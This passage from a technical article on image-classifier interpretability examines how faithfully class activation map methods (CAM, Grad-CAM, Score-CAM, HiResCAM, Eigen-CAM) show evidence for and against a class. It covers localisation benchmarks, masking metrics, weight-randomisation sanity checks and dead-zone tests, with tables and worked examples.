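Li and colleagues also used the CUB dataset to test whether DiffCAM finds the body parts that distinguish one bird species from another. For pairs of similar species, its precision was 0.61 and its recall 0.17, compared with 0.60 and 0.16 for GALORE, an earlier method. Both methods therefore missed most of the distinguishing parts. The networks may not have used those parts, so the low recall doesn't necessarily mean that the maps were wrong.

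### Another meaning of negative evidence

Some papers use "negative evidence" to mean something else. In *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification*, Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2022) try to outline tumours and glands in microscope images of tissue. Like F-CAM, their method trains a decoder to separate the region of interest from the background. They use "negative evidence" to mean pixels where the normalised class activation map is low, and whole images that contain no region of interest.

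During training, they pick background pixels at random, with probabilities proportional to 1 minus the normalised map. For the min-max version of $M_A$, these weights would be 0 in the top left cell, 0.8 in the top right, and 1 in each bottom cell. The empty cell would be almost as likely to be picked as background as either cell that lowered the score. That is sensible for drawing outlines, since neither the empty cell nor the grass is part of the object.

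But such a decoder can't show what counted against a class, because it barely distinguishes a lack of evidence for the class from evidence against it. A pathologist who wanted to know which tissue lowered a classifier's score for a diagnosis would still need the classifier's own signed map.

### Removing the regions that count against a class

It is possible to look for negative evidence in the image itself. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, use a method unrelated to CAM that replaces each patch of 8 by 8 pixels and observes how the probability changes. A second network, trained on ImageNet, generates several plausible replacements from the surrounding pixels, and the method averages the classifier's probabilities over them. The patch's value is the pointwise mutual information,

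$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{class} \mid \text{original image})}{P(\text{class} \mid \text{image without the patch})}.$$

If a class has a probability of 0.2 with the patch and an average probability of 0.4 without it, the value is −1 bit, so the patch is evidence against the class.

In one example from Yi and colleagues, VGG19 mistook an ox for a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The map for "ox" showed the animal's face as evidence for the class and its horns as evidence against it, while the horns supported "hartebeest". Yi and colleagues explain that all the hartebeests in the training photographs have horns, but not all the oxen do. In another photograph, which VGG19 classified as a balloon, a parachute's fabric counted as evidence for "balloon" and its ropes as evidence against it. A heatmap with only positive values would show the ox's face and the parachute's fabric, but not the horns or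 the ropes.

They also tested whether the negative regions lowered the network's confidence. When they removed these regions step by step from ImageNet test images, the average probability of the top class rose. This partly follows from the method, which picks patches whose individual removal raises the probability. But the effects of separate patches don't always add up, so the test was still useful in showing that removing many together also raised the network's confidence.

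These maps avoid several limits of class activation maps. They start from patches of the photograph, so they need no assumption about which pixels a grid cell represents, and they use probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every class score. In principle, they can also show that a missing feature counts against a class. If the generator would often put a spot on a plain part of an animal's coat, and spots would make "leopard" more likely, the plain patch counts against "leopard". With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, this can work only for small features, because the surrounding pixels already determine whether something as large as a horn is there.

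The main drawback of Yi and colleagues' method is its running time, which was up to half an hour per image on one graphics processor, although they say approximations can reduce this to a couple of minutes. A signed or contrastive class activation map takes almost no extra computation once the network has classified the image.

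## What tests of the maps prove

Algebra establishes how the raw map relates to the class score, so no experiment is needed. Researchers use experiments to judge the maps that people see, and to compare the many variants of CAM whose values don't add up to the score. Eshghi and colleagues call this evaluation fragmented because research groups measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness with different protocols. The results can also conflict, since one kind of map has done very well at finding objects but very badly at showing what a network used.

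### Drawing boxes around objects

Zhou and colleagues test localisation by turning each map into a box. They keep the pixels whose value is above 20 percent of the map's maximum, find the largest connected region among them, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains it. On ILSVRC, one of the network's five guesses must have both the right class and a good box, which means that the predicted and true boxes share more than half of the area they cover together. These were the results on the test images:

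| Method | Boxes used in training | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM on GoogLeNet-GAP | No | 42.9 |
| CAM on GoogLeNet-GAP, with extra rules for choosing boxes | No | 37.1 |
| Backpropagation (gradients at the pixels) | No | 46.4 |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2 |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9 |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7 |

Coming within three points of AlexNet at locating objects, without training on any annotated boxes, was remarkable in 2015. But the comparison makes CAM look better than it is, because GoogLeNet, the network used here, is a much better classifier than AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method was still far behind GoogLeNet trained with boxes.

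The two CAM results come from the same network. For the better one, Zhou and colleagues used the five guesses differently, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and one loose box for the third. They adopted this rule because it helped on the validation images, for which they had the true boxes. The rule lowered the error by 5.8 points without changing the maps. Switching from max to average pooling, which does change the maps, lowered the error on the validation images by only 2.3 points. A localisation score therefore depends heavily on how one draws the box.

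Later methods had a similar problem. Researchers claimed to learn localisation from image labels alone but used annotated boxes to choose settings and the best models, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of annotated images, separate from the test images. The five most recent methods were then not much better than CAM, and they did worse than a localiser simply trained on the few annotated images.

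The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), argues that the task is ill-posed if a method has only image-level labels. If every photograph labelled "wolf" contains both a wolf and snow, the labels don't indicate which of the two the word refers to. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues chose the model using class labels and the threshold using the image itself. Localisation was significantly worse than when annotated boxes guided these choices, although automatically generated boxes recovered most of the loss.

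CAM often fails on these benchmarks because it highlights only part of the object. Yasuki and Taki explain that training tends to give large weights to channels that respond to small, distinctive areas. Suppose a bird's head activates one channel in 2 cells and its body activates another in 12 cells, always with a value of 1. If both channels add 12 to the score, the weights must be 6 for the head and 1 for the body, and the map has these same values in those areas. Since the threshold is 1.2, the box contains only the head and is therefore wrong, even though the map accounts exactly for the score.

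Some newer networks largely avoid this. Yasuki and Taki report that, on CUB, ordinary CAM drew a sufficiently accurate box for 73.2 percent of images with a ResNet and 90.99 percent with RepLKNet, a network with very large kernels. The best earlier methods based on convolutional networks reached 92 to 93 percent, but needed special training or complex processing of the maps. These figures use each method's best-performing threshold. Yasuki and Taki attribute RepLKNet's success to feature maps that cover whole objects. They found little support for the common view that its large effective receptive field is the main reason.

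A method that doesn't use CAM got an even better result, 93.6 percent. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern of variation in a set of data, to RepLKNet's feature maps and uses the first component as the heatmap. It outperformed all the methods that use the class weights, even though without those weights it can't explain why the network chose one species over another.

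A good localisation score can be evidence against a map. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map would produce a box that misses the wolf. Adjusting the map to cover the animal would improve the score but make the explanation worse. Similarly, one of Zhou and colleagues' maps for "brushing teeth" marks the toothbrush. It would fail a test based on boxes around people, although the toothbrush may be what the network used.

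Localisation would be a fair test of faithfulness if people already knew that the network relied on the whole object, but they usually make the map to find out what the network relies on.

### Hiding parts of the photograph

Masking tests are closer to the question of faithfulness, because they measure the network's response instead of comparing the map with a person's annotation. One such measure is average drop, which Oh and Noh used to test their sigmoid head. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, multiply each photograph by its map, so that dim regions go dark, and compute

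$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; y_i - o_i)}{y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the network's confidence in the class for photograph $i$ and $o_i$ is its confidence for the masked version. Its companion, increase in confidence, is the percentage of photographs for which $o_i$ is larger than $y_i$.

Suppose masking lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 for one photograph and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 for another. The first drop is 25 percent, and the second counts as zero because the formula ignores rises, so the average drop is 12.5 percent. The increase in confidence is 50 percent, because confidence rose for one of the two photographs. A map with a value of 1 everywhere would have a perfect average drop of zero, since it hides nothing.

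Englebert and colleagues scored Poly-CAM by combining two tests, deletion and insertion, which use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Deletion removes pixels and insertion restores them, and each test's score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as the pixels change. A lower score is better for deletion and a higher score is better for insertion.

Dekdegue and colleagues applied all four measures to ResNet-50. Score-CAM, one of the methods they tested, uses each enlarged feature map as a mask and weights the channel by the class score that results. Their own Fusion-CAM combines Score-CAM with Grad-CAM. The ImageNet results, in percent, include these:

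| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 18.23 | 61.19 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 21.13 | 64.90 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 19.26 | 67.12 |

Fusion-CAM's average drop is about half of Grad-CAM's, but Grad-CAM has the best deletion score of the three. Part of Fusion-CAM's advantage in average drop comes from its design, because it weights each map by masking the photograph with it and measuring the class score, which is almost the same procedure as the average drop test.

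These numbers don't show how well an uninformative map would do. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) compares Grad-CAM's pixel order with a random order on 200 photographs, using a small network trained to recognise hand signs. The deletion score was 0.081 with Grad-CAM and 0.211 with the random order, and the insertion scores were 0.888 and 0.605. This is good evidence that the bright pixels in the Grad-CAM maps matter more to that network than pixels chosen at random.

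A map can rank the pixels fairly well and still get almost the worst possible average drop. In the same study, Grad-CAM++ also clearly beat the random order, with 0.110 for deletion and 0.774 for insertion, but its average drop was 97.40 percent, compared with 53.71 percent for Grad-CAM. Its maps are so compact that multiplying the photograph by them removes nearly everything the network needs.

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used the same procedure on a network that recognises plant diseases, mostly from photographs of leaves. The two kinds of map had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly above the 0.902 for a random order. On deletion, both maps did worse than the random order, scoring 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225.

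Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so the network can still recognise the disease when one compact region is removed. They conclude that insertion and average drop are the more informative measures for such photographs. The explanation is plausible, but they chose between the measures after seeing the results.

The random order may also be a poor control. Removing pixels in the map's order blurs one connected region, while removing them at random scatters blurred pixels over the whole photograph and leaves a fine speckle. In the same study, the plant network kept more than 90 percent accuracy at four of five levels of blur, but moderate noise reduced its accuracy from 99.57 to 67.33 percent. If the network reacts to speckle as it does to noise, random removal lowers its confidence whichever pixels are removed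 first.

Speckle would also slow the recovery when pixels return in random order, so it could account for some or all of the small advantage on insertion. A fairer control would keep the map's shape but put it in the wrong place, for example by using another photograph's map. Speckle can't explain the deletion result in the sign-language study, because it would have made the random order harder to beat.

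Masked photographs are also unlike the training images, so a classifier's confidence may fall because of the dark or blurred patch itself. One remedy is remove-and-retrain, a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 and that *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what remains, so damaged images are no longer unlike the training data. If the map found the important pixels, the new classifiers should be much less accurate.

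But the new classifiers can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If the original network identified wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map would highlight the snow, and the test would remove it. A new classifier could then learn to recognise the wolf itself and remain accurate, so the faithful map would fail the test. Remove-and-retrain measures how much information about the class remains in the photographs, not which information the original network used.

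Masking tests can also favor a map that leaves out evidence against a class. In the two-channel example, keeping only the features in the top left cell removes the grass, which raises the score for A from 2 to 4 and lowers the score for B from 0 to −1. The probability of A rises from 0.88 to 0.99, which counts as a success for the clipped map. But the probability rises because the masked cells contained evidence against A, which the clipped map fails to show.

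### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some attribution methods produce maps that hardly depend on the network or on the data it learned from. These methods behave much like an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph without using a classifier. An edge detector's output can look like a sensible explanation because the outlines of an object draw attention to the object.

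One check replaces the weights in a trained network's last layer with random numbers, then those in the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer, making a new map at each step. Researchers compare each new map with the original, often by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels. If the map barely changes while the network loses everything it has learned, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

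The second check is to train a network on images with random labels. Such a network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps shouldn't mark the features that distinguish them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that many methods still produced sensible-looking explanations for a handwritten zero, and that only two of those tested fully passed both checks.

Draelos and Carin note that Grad-CAM passes the randomization test. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a detailed gradient map to sharpen it, fails because its maps still looked convincing after the network's weights were randomized. For this method at least, sharp detail was a poor sign that the map reflected what the network had learned.

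The check is useful for ruling methods out, but passing it means little. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes it as a necessary condition that even the simplest methods should meet. A class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so changing the weights will almost always change the map. Suppose random numbers replace class A's weights of 1 and −0.5 in the two-channel example with −0.4 and 0.7. The map changes from

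$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{to} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 & 0 \\ 1.4 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A method that reversed every sign would respond just as strongly to a change in the weights, even though it would present the grass as evidence for the class and the muzzle as evidence against it. The check therefore shows that the weights affect the map, but not that they affect it correctly. It also can't reveal an upsampling error, because software enlarges the map the same way before and after the weights change.

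The result can also depend on how one compares the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the absolute value of the correlation, so a map and its exact opposite count as identical. In its test, rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary correlation when the final classification layer was randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that, for some methods in the original study, numerical measures distinguished between maps that looked very similar by eye.

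Ahmed and Syfullah, and separately Mandal and colleagues, ran a short version of the check, randomising the last stage of the network and the classifier on top of it. Both times, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform, with no trace of the hand or the leaf. This supports their conclusion that the maps depend on learned weights and are not just outlines. The test doesn't show that each region's brightness matches its contribution to the score.

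### A network that cannot see part of the photograph

A test of faithfulness is much more decisive when researchers know in advance what the network can use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a classifier that ignores the bottom of every photograph, so a map that highlights anything there must be wrong.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues started with a version of VGG-16 whose last grid has 14 by 14 cells. The network flattens this grid and passes it to several fully connected layers, so each cell has its own weights. The researchers set the weights for the bottom nine rows to zero and kept them there during training, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores.

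Those nine rows lie over 144 of the photograph's 224 rows of pixels, but the dead zone, the part the network can't use, is only 54 pixels high, or 24 percent of the image. This is because the cells in the fifth row have receptive fields that reach far below them. By Araujo and colleagues' formulas, these fields are 196 pixels wide and end at pixel 169, counting from 0, so only the bottom 54 rows have no influence. The network still worked reasonably well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5 percent on ImageNet, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the restriction.

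Two sets of images, STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN, ensure that the dead zone contains something to highlight. Each set has 100 images, one for each of 100 kinds of animal. STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal, which leaves a visible seam. STACK-GEN consists of pictures from an image generator that show one animal on top of another, cropped so that the lower animal is mostly in the dead zone.

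They measured how much of each map fell in the dead zone by squaring the map's values, adding them up, and taking the square root, first for the dead zone and then for the whole image. The score is the first result as a percentage of the second. The averages were as follows:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
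| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A score of 22.7 for one image means that the dead zone holds about 5 percent of the map's sum of squared values, not 22.7 percent of its total brightness. Grad-CAM put much less in the dead zone than a uniform map, which would score about 49, but the correct amount is zero. The scores also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

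Eigen-CAM scored worse than a uniform map. It uses the first principal component of the feature maps and ignores the classifier's weights, much like the method that produced Yasuki and Taki's best boxes. It can find an animal whether or not the classifier can use the animal, which helps localisation but is a serious fault in an explanation.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer that doesn't use the lower half of the grid. Before training, with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image beneath isn't completely black, including in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum for that expected value is larger where the image patch is brighter.

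The theorem depends on clipping. With random weights centred on zero, the sum that Grad-CAM computes is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero. Clipping sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive, so the theorem doesn't show that the unclipped map favours unused regions. The experiment is more important, because it shows that trained networks can have the same problem.

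The problem arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients into one coefficient for each channel. If a channel has a weight of 1 in the top half of the grid and 0 in the bottom half, Grad-CAM applies 0.5 to both, so the map highlights active cells in the unused half. Upsampling does not cause the error, which is already present on the small grid. HiResCAM's maps scored zero even after Taimeskhanov and colleagues enlarged them to the size of the image.

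HiResCAM's perfect test score doesn't mean its map is accurate at the pixel level. The map's values are zero in the bottom nine rows of cells, so with bilinear interpolation the heatmap is blank from about pixel 88 down. But pixels 88 to 169, more than a third of the photograph, can affect the class score through the receptive fields of the cells above. The test only penalises heat in the dead zone, so it can't detect evidence that the heatmap misses in this band. Pixels near the bottom of the band probably have little influence, but those near the top may have much more.

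The experiment also doesn't refute CAM on a network with global average pooling (GAP), where averaging the gradients changes nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test CAM itself. They defend their theorem's single linear layer by saying that this design has been dominant since ResNet, but ResNet averages each feature map before the linear layer, whereas their model flattens it. They list networks like ResNet as future work.

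Heatmaps from networks with global average pooling (GAP) can still highlight the wrong pixels, because each position in the feature map has a receptive field that covers a wide area of the image. Testing a network whose output doesn't depend on the bottom of the image isn't designed to measure that error.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao and colleagues built related tests by arranging several photographs in a grid and connecting the score for a class to only one panel. A correct map should be blank everywhere else. In DiFull, the network processes the panels separately, so nothing outside the connected panel can influence the score. In DiPart, the convolutional layers run across the whole grid, so receptive fields near a border extend into the neighbouring panels. A method that applies one coefficient per channel to the entire grid should have trouble with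 both tests, for the same reason as in the dead zone.

DiPart also provides some evidence about receptive fields. Rao and colleagues found that DiPart gave nearly the same results as DiFull. Methods that trace the score back to the pixels marked only a narrow strip outside the correct panel. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) repeated the comparison with larger networks, including ResNet-152, and reached the same conclusion. This agrees with the finding that effective receptive fields are much smaller than full ones, and suggests that a heatmap usually picks out the right panel. The test doesn't show whether the heat is in the right place within that panel, and most uses of a heatmap depend on that.
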